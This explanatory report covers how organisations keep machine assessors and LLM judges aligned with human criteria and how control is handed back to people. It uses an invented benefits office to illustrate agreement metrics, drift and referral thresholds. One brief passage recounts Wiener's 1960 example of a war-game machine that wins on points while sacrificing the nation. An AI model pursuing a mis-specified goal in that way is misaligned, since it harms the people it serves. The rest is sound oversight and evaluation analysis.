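# Keeping Machine Assessment in Line with Human Criteria and Handing Control Back to People

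## What is delegated when a machine assesses and decides

In a delegated decision system, a machine decides some cases or runs a process on people's behalf, while people keep the authority to decide. Examples include an agency letting software approve benefit claims, an exam board letting a program mark essays, a firm letting one language model grade another's answers, and a driver letting a car change lanes by itself.

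Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, define delegation to an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks) as a transfer of the authority to execute a task. They add that users also hand over considerable discretion, because their short instructions leave most of the method open. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, count a transfer as delegation only if it also assigns responsibility for the outcome.

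Anyone who delegates decisions in this way has to keep the machine's verdicts in line with the standards people would apply themselves, for as long as the machine is in use. They also need a way to return a decision, or control of a running process, to a person who is able to take it.

### The assessor and the human criteria

The assessor is the part of the system that scores or classifies cases. It may be a classifier, which sorts new cases into classes based on patterns in past ones, or a reward model, which gives an output a score that predicts how good people would find it. It may also be an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that receives written criteria and a case and returns a verdict or a score. People build LLM judges because human experts, though still the gold standard for judging text, cost too much and take too long, according to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity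 of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026).

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adopts an earlier survey's description of the LLM judge as a function. Its inputs are the item, the criteria, the type of evaluation (one item at a time, a pair or a list) and sometimes a reference answer. Its output is a score, label or ranking, to which the judge can add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For a benefit claim, the item would be the claimant's file, the criteria would be the eligibility rules, and the output would be a one-word label. Such judges are already widely used. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) refers to hundreds of documented deployments and to many studies that found the judges unreliable.

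The human criteria are the standards by which the responsible people would judge the cases. Some are written down, but others show only in people's decisions. For example, a benefits rule may apply to a claimant who "lives alone", and caseworkers may for years have ignored a student son who comes home for the summer, though no manual mentions him. The office therefore checks or corrects its assessor against human verdicts on particular cases, called reference labels. Agreement is the degree to which the assessor's verdicts match these labels on a stated set of cases. There are several ways to measure it, and they can give quite different results.

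### A benefits office

The running example is an invented benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a day. Its machine assessor approves, refuses or refers each one. The office has twenty caseworkers, who can each decide 40 claims in an eight-hour day, at twelve minutes per claim. Together they can decide 800 claims, or 8% of the total. The other 9,200 get only a machine verdict. Deciding every claim by hand would take 250 caseworkers.

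A manager's span of control is the organisation theorists' term for the number of workers one person can effectively manage. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to machines and ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. In the benefits office, staffing limits human review to 800 claims, but the number that need it may be higher or lower.

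The simplest way for the office to choose which claims to refer is to set a confidence threshold. The assessor estimates the probability that each verdict is correct. The office lets the verdict stand if that probability reaches the threshold and otherwise refers the claim to a caseworker. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, uses two quantities to describe the result of such a rule. Coverage is the share of cases that the machine decides, which is 92% at this office. Selective risk is the share of those cases that it decides wrongly. If the selective risk were 2%, the office would issue 184 wrong decisions every day without a caseworker having opened the file. A higher threshold usually lowers coverage and is meant to lower the risk too. But the office has little room to raise it, because at 1,200 referrals a day it would fall another 400 claims behind each day.

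A case can also be referred because the assessor answers "I don't know", if that is one of its possible answers. To the caseworker, this looks the same as a referral made by the threshold rule. *GLiDE* distinguishes the two because a model has to learn from training examples when to answer "I don't know", whereas the office applies a threshold after the model has run and can change it at any time.

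### Referral and the handback of running control

Handback is the return of a decision or of ongoing control from the machine to a person, whichever of them starts it. A referral is the handback of a single case before anyone has decided it. A referred claim goes into a queue, and the wait can be serious for the claimant, but the file doesn't change in the meantime, so the caseworker can review it from the beginning.

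Control of a running process is harder to give back because the process continues during the handover. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres for every second the driver needs to look up and understand the road. An agent in the middle of a task may have edited half the files and sent some of the messages, so whoever steps in must start from a situation they did not create. Takeover is when the person actually assumes control after a handback begins, which may happen late or never. Fallback is what the machine does if no one takes over in time.

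Since the 1970s, engineers have used scales to grade how control is divided between people and machines. The first appeared in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten levels of automation run from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing the whole job and deciding whether to tell anyone. The best-known later scale is SAE J3016, which defines levels of driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites it as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

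In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They hold that the developer chooses an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step. The levels also differ in whether the user can take the work back. A user in the collaborator role who sees the agent loop endlessly through a search for papers can take over at any time. A user in the consultant role may only be able to pause the agent and request changes, not do the work directly.

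Two sources describe the top level of the scale differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* says the observer can only monitor. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, describes the same level as having no means of user involvement, but it records emergency stops separately. Neither description gives the observer a way to resume the work.

When a system refers some cases to people, the level of automation varies from case to case, so no single level on any of these scales describes the whole benefits office. Its caseworkers decide 800 claims a day and are at best observers for the other 9,200.

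### Wiener's argument of 1960

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, already described both problems and how one depends on the other. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), argued that the designer of a machine that learns no longer has an effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. He was disputing a belief he met everywhere, that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that they can therefore step in and change its course whenever they want. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted the weights it used to rate moves in light of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

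Wiener gave two reasons why people may fail to intervene. The first is lack of time, since a car may hit the wall before its driver can see the danger and stop. The second is lack of information. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could have halted production on any day in the six months before he went bankrupt, but he did not know he needed to until he had a mountain of unsalable bottles.

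Wiener concluded from this that people who use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His gravest example was a machine trained on war games to conduct a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but sacrifice the nation.

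The conditional links the two problems in a trade-off, since the less people can intervene, the more exactly the purpose has to be right from the start. The benefits office is closer to the bottle factory than to the car. Each refusal can be reversed on appeal, but in a month of twenty working days 184,000 claims go through without a human reading them, and a mistake in how the assessor treats, say, seasonal workers may take months to surface. Wiener's remedy also has a gap, because he asked for certainty about the purpose when the machine is started, and a benefits office's purposes change every time the legislature amends the law.

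His point about information has some recent support. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents go wrong, and the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These are impressions, and nobody tested what the users would have noticed, but they are consistent with the bottle factory case.

Automation's effect on the person at the controls became clear somewhat later. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how, over the previous fifteen years, automation had created more and more jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

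### Why the two problems are linked

Keeping the assessor accurate and staffing the referral desk can't be left to two teams working separately, because which cases should be referred depends on how well both the machine and the person would decide them. Researchers study referral under the name "learning to defer", and *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the best possible rule for when all errors are equally serious: a case goes to the person if the probability that they would decide it correctly is greater than the probability that the machine's most likely verdict is correct.

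Suppose caseworkers decide a certain kind of housing claim correctly, by the office's own criteria, 85% of the time. The machine assessor correctly estimates that it is right 90% of the time, so it decides these claims itself instead of passing them to caseworkers. Then the criteria change. The assessor is now right only 60% of the time, but its estimate is still 90%, so it still doesn't pass the claims on. Its failure to adjust to the new criteria makes its decisions less accurate and also keeps the claims from the caseworkers who would have caught the errors.

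Experiments with automated judges partly support this. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an inexpensive judge accepts its own confident verdicts and passes the rest to a stronger LLM judge. This scheme depends on how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. That is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.84 on pairs of answers that matched in style and 0.76 on pairs in which style was misleading. On prose without a reference answer, every LLM judge tested was near chance but still confident. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) finds a related weakness in methods that promise a set level of agreement with humans, which is that they assume agreement rises with confidence, and this can fail on new data.

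*System Switch* (2026) compared two ways of referring 30% of a fast model's decisions to a slower, stronger one: choosing the least confident 30%, or choosing 30% at random. Choosing by confidence raised accuracy by 15 percentage points more than choosing at random for a model with an AUROC of 0.89, and by 5 points more for one at 0.77. For two models at about 0.6, it did no better than random choice. In this experiment, as in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the hard cases went to another model, so neither shows how people would have judged them.

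In the same experiment, however, one model answered no better after training on the task than its untrained version, yet its confidence was informative (0.87), and it did well once it could pass on half its decisions. A weak assessor can therefore still be good at choosing which decisions to refer. Outdated criteria are a different problem. An assessor that still applies last year's rule will find many claims clear because they were clear under that rule, so there is no reason to expect its confidence to drop.

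The caseworkers' judgments in the comparison can also change, and the machine can cause this. In a user study, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that people judged less accurately when one class dominated the cases they received, and that they made the errors on cases from that class. If the machine starts to refer mostly claims that deserve refusal, caseworkers may become worse at recognising them. People who rarely decide may also lose the skill over time; Tomašev and colleagues warn of a principal who can delegate but can no longer judge the result.

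Such a person can neither take over from the assessor nor correct it. The office uses the caseworkers' verdicts as its reference labels. If the caseworkers no longer understand the criteria well, the office cannot tell from a fall in agreement whether the machine's judgments have changed or the caseworkers' have, and an assessor adjusted to match the caseworkers would repeat their mistakes on 9,200 claims a day.

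## Human criteria and how agreement with them is measured

"Human criteria" can mean the written rule, the verdicts people give, or the verdicts they would give after reflection and discussion. All three lead to the same decision on most benefits claims, so a benefits office can go for years without noticing that it has never chosen between them.

Suppose the office pays a supplement to claimants who live alone, and its manual defines this as having no other resident at the address at any time in the year. A widow applies whose son studies in another city. He spends July to September at home, works full-time and pays her rent. Under the manual, she gets nothing. The caseworker follows the office's habit of ignoring students and approves the supplement for the whole year. If three caseworkers and a supervisor discussed the case for half an hour, they might conclude that she should get it for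 nine months, because the supplement is meant for people who cover their housing costs alone and her son, unlike most students, helps with those costs while he is home.

An assessor that matched any one of these decisions would be wrong by the other two standards. Each standard also has a practical problem. The manual covers every claim, but someone has to interpret it to reach a verdict. Past verdicts are plentiful, but they include slips and habits that nobody would defend if asked, and the habits may change over the years. The considered verdict is closest to what the office wants, but the office has one for almost no claims, because each takes four people half an hour. A caseworker could decide ten claims in those two hours of work.

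Discussing only the cases on which people differ takes less work. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) did something close to this in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, where they compared human and machine scores for customer-service conversations. Three trained annotators scored each conversation independently. If they disagreed strongly, a fourth, senior annotator settled the matter instead of a majority vote. This wouldn't have helped with the widow's claim, because any three caseworkers in the office would have approved it out of the same habit, and without a disagreement it wouldn't have gone to a supervisor.

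An LLM judge can also depart from the criteria in its instructions. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four LLM judges compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and give an overall verdict. In a regression, the five scores failed to explain 26% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and around 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning mode off. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so the judges hardly distinguished between them.

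These models are old, and the test may be too strict. The instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion should count in the domain at hand. If a judge did so faithfully, a regression with one set of weights for all questions would only partly explain its verdicts. Caseworkers might not do much better on the same test. Still, an office that puts its manual into an LLM judge's instructions can't assume that the verdicts follow from the manual.

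### Cases with more than one right verdict

Caseworkers would still disagree about some claims after a long discussion, because more than one verdict is right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can come from missing context, as when a file doesn't show whether a lodger has moved out. It can also come from a term the criteria only partly define, such as "alone" for a claimant whose partner stays four nights a week. A single caseworker may find approval and refusal equally defensible, so indeterminacy is different from disagreement between people.

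The usual way of checking an LLM judge hides whether human raters would have accepted more than one verdict. Each rater has to pick one verdict, which is known as forced choice, and the evaluators then merge the picks into a single "gold" label, typically the most frequent one. Suppose seven of ten caseworkers approve a claim and three refuse it. The seven may think only approval is right and the three only refusal, or all ten may find either verdict acceptable, with seven happening to pick approval. The gold label is "approve" in both cases, so an LLM judge that refuses the claim counts as wrong, even though in the second case every caseworker would have accepted its verdict.

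Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, no number of forced-choice verdicts can distinguish these situations unless the instructions cover what to do when several verdicts fit. A "maybe" option with a clear rule for its use would be enough. Where that isn't possible, they ask raters for a response set, which contains every verdict the rater considers reasonable. They ask the LLM judge for the same and compare how often each verdict appears in the human and LLM sets.

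This lets whoever uses the assessor decide how to treat open cases. For example, a content moderator may want to remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while a benefits office may decide to give claimants the benefit of the doubt. With forced choice, each rater has already made that decision in their own way, and nobody can see how they made it.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers took 11 rating tasks that already had human ratings, on properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They had commercial LLMs rate the same items, ten times per item, both with forced choice and with response sets. Then they picked the best judge by various measures of agreement and checked how well it filtered out bad outputs and estimated what share of outputs were bad. In the published version, which covers nine LLMs, judges picked on forced-choice agreement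 did up to 31% worse than judges picked with response sets. In the toxicity task of an earlier version, which covers eight LLMs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choice, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than those of Mistral Small, which ranked first by response sets and seventh on forced choice.

The rankings change because LLMs differ from one another, and so presumably from people, in which verdict they choose when more than one seems acceptable. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the researchers estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one. The estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

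The human data in the experiment is partly simulated. The existing data held only forced-choice ratings, so the researchers assumed a range of rates at which people would also have accepted the other verdict, and calculated the results for each. They took the range from their measurements of the LLMs. The 31% is therefore the worst result under these assumptions, and real raters may resolve doubt in a way that makes the loss smaller.

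An office could still use the remedy, because it takes little extra rating. A sample of 100 items rated in both formats was enough to correct the forced-choice data for the rest, with results almost as good as those from full response sets. An office that has only old forced-choice verdicts can at least compare the assessor with the full split of votes, 70 to 30 in the example, instead of the majority label. One way is to measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assessor's distribution from the human one. This picked assessors nearly as well as response sets did, up to the point where people would have accepted the other verdict in about 20% to 30% of cases.

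### Agreement on a thousand claims

Suppose the office has settled its rules for doubtful cases, so that each claim has one right verdict. It draws 1,000 claims at random from a week's 50,000, and the assessor and a caseworker each decide every claim in the sample. At twelve minutes per claim, this takes 25 caseworker-days.

The caseworkers should make their own judgments before they see the machine's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited language models that recommend products and films, using a labeling form that showed people the LLM judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls the labels toward the judge, which makes agreement look higher than it is.

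The office's results are as follows:

| | Caseworker refuses | Caseworker approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine refuses | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Machine approves | 60 | 880 | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of claims on which the two verdicts match, which is (40 + 880) / 1,000, or 92%. That is only two percentage points higher than the agreement of an assessor that approves everything without reading it, which would match the caseworkers on 900 claims, or 90%.

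Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If the machine refused 6% of claims and the caseworkers independently refused 10%, both would refuse 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.6% of claims and both would approve 0.94 × 0.90 = 84.6%, so chance agreement is 85.2%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) = 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the assessor that approves everything gets 0.

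Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity*, the large test of LLM judges mentioned earlier, compared the two for 21 judges on three benchmarks. With kappa also put on a 100-point scale, raw agreement was higher by an average of 38.6 points on one benchmark, 24.0 on another and 10.4 on the third. At the benefits office the gap is 46 points.

But kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the same assessor, with the same weaknesses, assessed 1,000 claims, half of which people would refuse. It would agree with them on only 69%, and kappa would be 0.38. If an office's kappa changes from one year to the next, the cause may be a change in who applies.

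Kappa also treats both kinds of error alike, which the office can't do. Of the 100 claims that caseworkers would refuse, the machine refuses 40, a sensitivity of 40%. Of the 900 that they would approve, it approves 880, a specificity of 97.8%. So for every 10,000 claims, the office pays 600 that its own staff would have turned down and refuses 200 people who should have been paid. The legislature or the office's management should decide which error is worse, and a single coefficient doesn't reflect that decision. The four counts in the table are more useful than any figure calculated from them, but they describe only outcomes, so they don't show when an assessor reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

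Some developers check an LLM judge against other LLM judges instead, to save the 25 days. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that they learn little from this. In its experiments, judges agreed because they favoured the same surface features of a text, and giving them the same rubric structure raised their agreement further without making them better at recognising quality.

### Agreement between people as the benchmark

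Whether a kappa of 0.46 is bad depends on how well caseworkers agree among themselves. To measure that agreement, the office has a second caseworker decide the same 1,000 claims independently.

Suppose the two caseworkers both refuse 80 claims, both approve 880, and each refuses 20 that the other approves. Their kappa is 0.78, well above the machine's, so the machine is a much poorer substitute for a colleague. Now suppose they both refuse 50, both approve 850, and each refuses 50 that the other approves. Their kappa is 0.44, slightly below the machine's, so the office could not justify calling the machine worse than its staff. The office would also have good reason to review its manual, because claimants' results would depend heavily on who opened the file.

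A machine that agrees with caseworkers as often as they agree with one another is therefore interchangeable with another caseworker, but a better assessor could agree with them more often. If each caseworker departs from the considered verdict on a random 5% of claims, two of them will agree on about 90.5% of claims, while an assessor that always gave the considered verdict would agree with either of them on 95%. The comparison is also misleading if caseworkers make the same mistakes, because they would then agree very well with one another, and an assessor that got those claims right would score lower than a colleague who got them wrong.

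The customer-service study by Singh and colleagues shows why an office needs to compare human annotators with each other as well as with the machine judge. It covered 242 retail and telecom conversations, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges. On telecom conversations in which the agent had no information about the user, the three annotators gave similar average scores for user experience (0.22, 0.19 and 0.21). The two judges' averages, calculated from the study's human-to-machine ratios, were about twice as high, at roughly 0.44 and 0.43.

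Annotators disagreed widely on how many turns an agent needed to recover from a speech-recognition error. In one set of telecom conversations, their averages were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0. A judge can't match all the annotators when they are so far apart, and its distance from any one of them is weak evidence of its quality. On two safety measures in telecom, the human scores were between three and six times as high as the judges'. The annotators differed moderately on these measures, but far too little to explain the gap.

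These figures compare averages over sets of conversations, which the researchers note is a weaker test than comparing individual verdicts. Two raters can have the same average while disagreeing about most conversations. Some of the human data is also odd. One annotator's retail scores are identical in all three experimental conditions, and some recall scores are above 1, which is normally the maximum.

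### Estimating the human refusal rate from the machine's

An office often needs to know how many claims its staff would refuse in total, for example to plan a budget, but has human verdicts for only a few claims and machine verdicts for all of them. The machine's refusal rate is misleading because, in the sample that people also judged, the machine refused 6% of claims and people refused 10%.

The bias can go in either direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge would give a score of 30% to a chatbot that got everything wrong and 90% to one that got everything right. Its score is accurate only for a chatbot that is right 75% of the time. It overrates weaker chatbots and underrates stronger ones.

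The correction comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. Let θ be the share of claims that people would refuse and p the share that the machine refuses. The machine refuses a proportion q₁ of the first group, its sensitivity. It also wrongly refuses a proportion 1 − q₀ of everyone else, where q₀ is its specificity. So

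p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With the office's figures, q₁ is 0.40 and q₀ is 0.978. A machine rate of 6% gives (0.06 + 0.978 − 1) / 0.378, which is 10%. This necessarily matches the caseworkers' rate, because the error rates come from the same sample.

Suppose that six months later the machine refuses 8% of claims. The formula now estimates that people would refuse 15.3%. Because the formula divides by 0.378, a two-point rise in the machine's rate raises the estimate by more than five points. The estimate holds only if the machine's error rates haven't changed. If people would still refuse 10% of claims, the machine could also have reached 8% by wrongly refusing 4.4% of sound claims instead of 2.2%, or by improving to catch 60% of the claims that people would refuse. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the office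 can't tell from the refusal rate which is true, so it has to label some recent claims to find out.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) studies this weakness in general. The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is often called J. The smaller J is, the more the formula magnifies any mismatch between the measured error rates and those that apply to the cases at hand. If evaluators measure error rates once and use them to correct the scores of two models, the correction can make the worse model look better. The variance of the estimate grows with 1/J², a factor of seven for the benefits office.

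The error rates are also uncertain. The office's sensitivity of 40% was estimated from 100 claims, and the true figure could easily be 30% or 50%. A machine rate of 6% would imply a human rate of 13.6% if the sensitivity were 30%, and 7.9% if it were 50%. With fewer labels, the correction can give impossible results. In the audit of recommenders, the specificity for the film data was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction worked better on the Amazon product data, where it left the order of the results unchanged.

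The correction also does not help individual claimants. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which largely cancelled out and shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points. Similarly, the benefits office can estimate the human refusal rate correctly and still have made 80 wrong decisions, 20 of them refusals and 60 approvals.

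"Prediction-Powered Inference" (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that doesn't assume constant error rates. The office takes the machine's refusal rate on all the week's claims and adds the caseworkers' refusal rate minus the machine's on a random sample of those claims. Here that is 6% plus 4 points, or 10%. Because the sample comes from the same week's claims, it doesn't matter whether the machine has changed since last year. The method also gives a valid confidence interval, a guarantee the office would lose if it relied on last year's sample. The interval is narrower than one from the human labels alone if the machine's verdicts are informative. For this office, it would narrow only from about ±1.9 points to ±1.7. If the machine disagreed with caseworkers on only 20 of the 1,000 claims, ten in each direction, the interval would shrink to about ±0.9. So the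 method saves the most labelling when the machine already agrees closely with caseworkers.

### Thresholds for accepting an assessor

Exam boards had to decide how much agreement is enough long before LLM judges existed. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets out the criteria that the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, applied to software that marks essays. These criteria were the field's standard reference for many years.

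They used quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three marks counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Agreement and correlation between the machine and a human marker should both be at least 0.70. At a correlation of 0.70, the machine's scores account for about half the variance in the human scores. The machine's agreement with a human marker should also be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers. The machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, and within 0.10 for each subgroup of candidates, because a program can be accurate overall and still mark down, for example, people who grew up with another language.

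The benefits office can apply the same tests. With only two possible verdicts, quadratic weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa, so the assessor's 0.46 is far below the 0.70 threshold. But if two caseworkers reach only 0.44 with each other, the assessor passes the comparison with people. It also narrowly passes the test of averages, since the difference between 6% and 10% is 0.148 standard deviations. This test is weak because an assessor that refused the right number of people but chose them at random would pass with a difference of zero.

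The number 0.70 is a convention. It does not account for how much harm an error does, and a wrong mark on a practice essay matters less than a refused benefit. The comparison with human markers and the check on subgroups are easier to justify because both test whether candidates would be worse off with the machine than with a person.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* finds that researchers routinely treat an LLM judge's raw scores as estimates of quality, without correcting for the judge's errors or giving a confidence interval. To show that a judge is reliable, its developers usually have it rank several chatbots and report how well the ranking correlates with one based on human preferences. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) examined eight popular automatic evaluators and found that all eight had high reported correlations of this kind. It also notes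 that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, a family of methods for training models on human preferences, report results from just one of these evaluators, AlpacaEval, and include no human evaluation.

### Comparing systems of similar quality

A high correlation over many chatbots is fairly easy to get, because some are much better than others. Developers mostly use the evaluators for harder comparisons, such as between two versions of a model that differ only in their training recipe. Xu and colleagues therefore measured the correlation again using only pairs of models with similar scores.

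They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, τ over all pairs was 0.87, which means the evaluator and the voters agreed on the order of about 93% of pairs. For pairs less than 2 points apart on AlpacaEval's own scale, τ was 0.20, which means they agreed on about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Recent papers that use this evaluator report improvements of roughly 2 points.

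The other evaluators showed similar falls at the same margin, from 0.77 to 0.21 for Arena-Hard and from 0.81 to 0.38 for MixEval. For AlpacaEval, τ recovered to 0.52 for pairs up to 5 points apart and 0.73 for pairs up to 10 points apart.

The low figure shows that a two-point gain on AlpacaEval is very weak evidence that people would prefer the new model, whatever the overall correlation. It doesn't show that the judges are poor at recognising quality, because some disagreement is expected when models are nearly tied. People also find such models hard to rank, and a second group of voters might put many of them in a different order.

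The study also found a problem with comparing every model with one fixed reference model, as AlpacaEval does. If the reference is much stronger than two models, both lose every comparison and get the same score, even if one is clearly better. To separate this effect from the LLM judge's errors, the researchers took 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and ranked models only by their results against a single reference. With each of the ten references they tried, the correlation with the official Chatbot Arena ranking was below 0.6. The comparison design was therefore enough to distort the ranking, even without an LLM judge.

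*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which deals with machine judges of search results, recommends comparing human and machine labels case by case, as well as comparing the rankings they produce. A judge's errors on individual documents can cancel out in one search engine's overall score but may not in another's.

Even a case-by-case comparison can hide poor agreement on hard claims. Most of the benefits office's claims are probably easy ones that any caseworker would approve. If 800 of the 1,000 sampled claims are easy and all 80 disagreements fall among the other 200, the assessor agrees with caseworkers on 92% of claims overall but on only 60% of the hard ones. To learn how the assessor handles hard claims, the office has to sample them separately.

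## Why agreement does not last

The benefits office's 92% agreement is specific to one week's claims, the assessor running that week and the standard its caseworkers applied. All three may be different a year later.

To keep them apart, write D_t for the distribution of cases at time t, meaning which kinds of case arrive and how often. J_t is the assessor at that time and H_t is the human standard, and each gives a verdict on any case x. Agreement is then

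A_t = P(J_t(x) = H_t(x)), with x drawn from D_t.

Agreement at time t is the share of current cases (D_t) on which the current assessor (J_t) gives the correct verdict under the current human standard (H_t). Drift is a change over time in D_t, J_t or H_t that alters this share.

The office sees only A_t, which doesn't show what has changed and may stay the same if two changes cancel each other out. It therefore helps to change one element while holding the other two fixed. In practice the elements often change together, and using the machine can start these changes, because people and other programs respond to its verdicts.

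### The cases change

Agreement can fall when the mix of claims changes, even if the assessor treats each kind of claim as before. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that the supplement for people living alone is now open to couples, and the share of claims that caseworkers would refuse rises from 10% to 20%. If the assessor's sensitivity stays at 40% and its specificity at 97.8%, agreement falls to 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 97.8%, or 86.2%.

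New kinds of case can do more damage, because they change the error rates. If a delivery company starts up in the city, its couriers will send in weekly earnings statements instead of payslips. An assessor that learned from payslips may count the couriers' takings as income without deducting fuel, and so refuse people who qualify.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained nine LLM judges to pick the better of two answers to a maths problem, using answers from older, weaker models, and then tested them on answers from newer, stronger models. One answer in each pair was correct and the other wrong, so the standard for judging stayed the same. All nine judges did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer answers did better on them, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

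The judges' unfamiliarity with the newer answers explains at least part of the fall. If the newer answers had simply been harder to judge, judges trained on them should have found the older ones easy, but eight of the nine did worse on the older ones. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges also did worse on problems they had not seen in training than on new answers to problems they had seen, in one case by more than ten points.

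These losses are modest, and they come from tasks with a known right answer. An office could see larger losses if its new claims differ from its old ones more than one generation of chatbots differs from the next.

### The assessor changes

An office that rents its LLM judge from a provider can lose agreement when the provider replaces the model, even if the claims and rules have not changed.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, using the conference's official review form and the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the papers in the main sample on the accept side of the scale. Opus 5.5, released that September, rated 12% on that side. Human reviewers did so in 31% of their reviews of the same papers. The gap between the two Opus versions was 52 percentage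 points on 183 randomly drawn papers, and two Gemini models differed by 53 points on 60 papers. When Guo ran the same version twice on the main sample of 24 papers, at most five papers moved to or from the accept side, so chance does not explain the gap.

Stating in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not close the gap. Opus 4.6 became even more generous, and Opus 5.5 did not change. The two versions still ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers, though their accept shares differed by 44 percentage points. A user with a fixed pass mark would have noticed the change at once, but it would have been much less noticeable to someone who only wanted the best ten papers.

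To find out where the harshness came from, Guo removed all scores from the reviews and had each version rate the other's written criticism. For Opus, replacing the earlier version's criticism with the later version's lowered the accept share by 35 percentage points, averaged over the two versions as scorers. After a rewrite into neutral language, the later version's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier version. Another model checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 of the papers and judged that 83% of the later version's were supported, compared with 87% of the earlier version's. The later version therefore seems mostly to have found more real faults, but this doesn't settle which version is closer to a sound human verdict. The study was a single-author preprint, and its comparison with the conference's decisions was still to come.

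A newer version of a model may be stricter or more lenient than the older one, so an office cannot plan for a shift in one direction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared how older and newer versions of three openly available models scored research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on specially constructed proposals, but on ordinary ones the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

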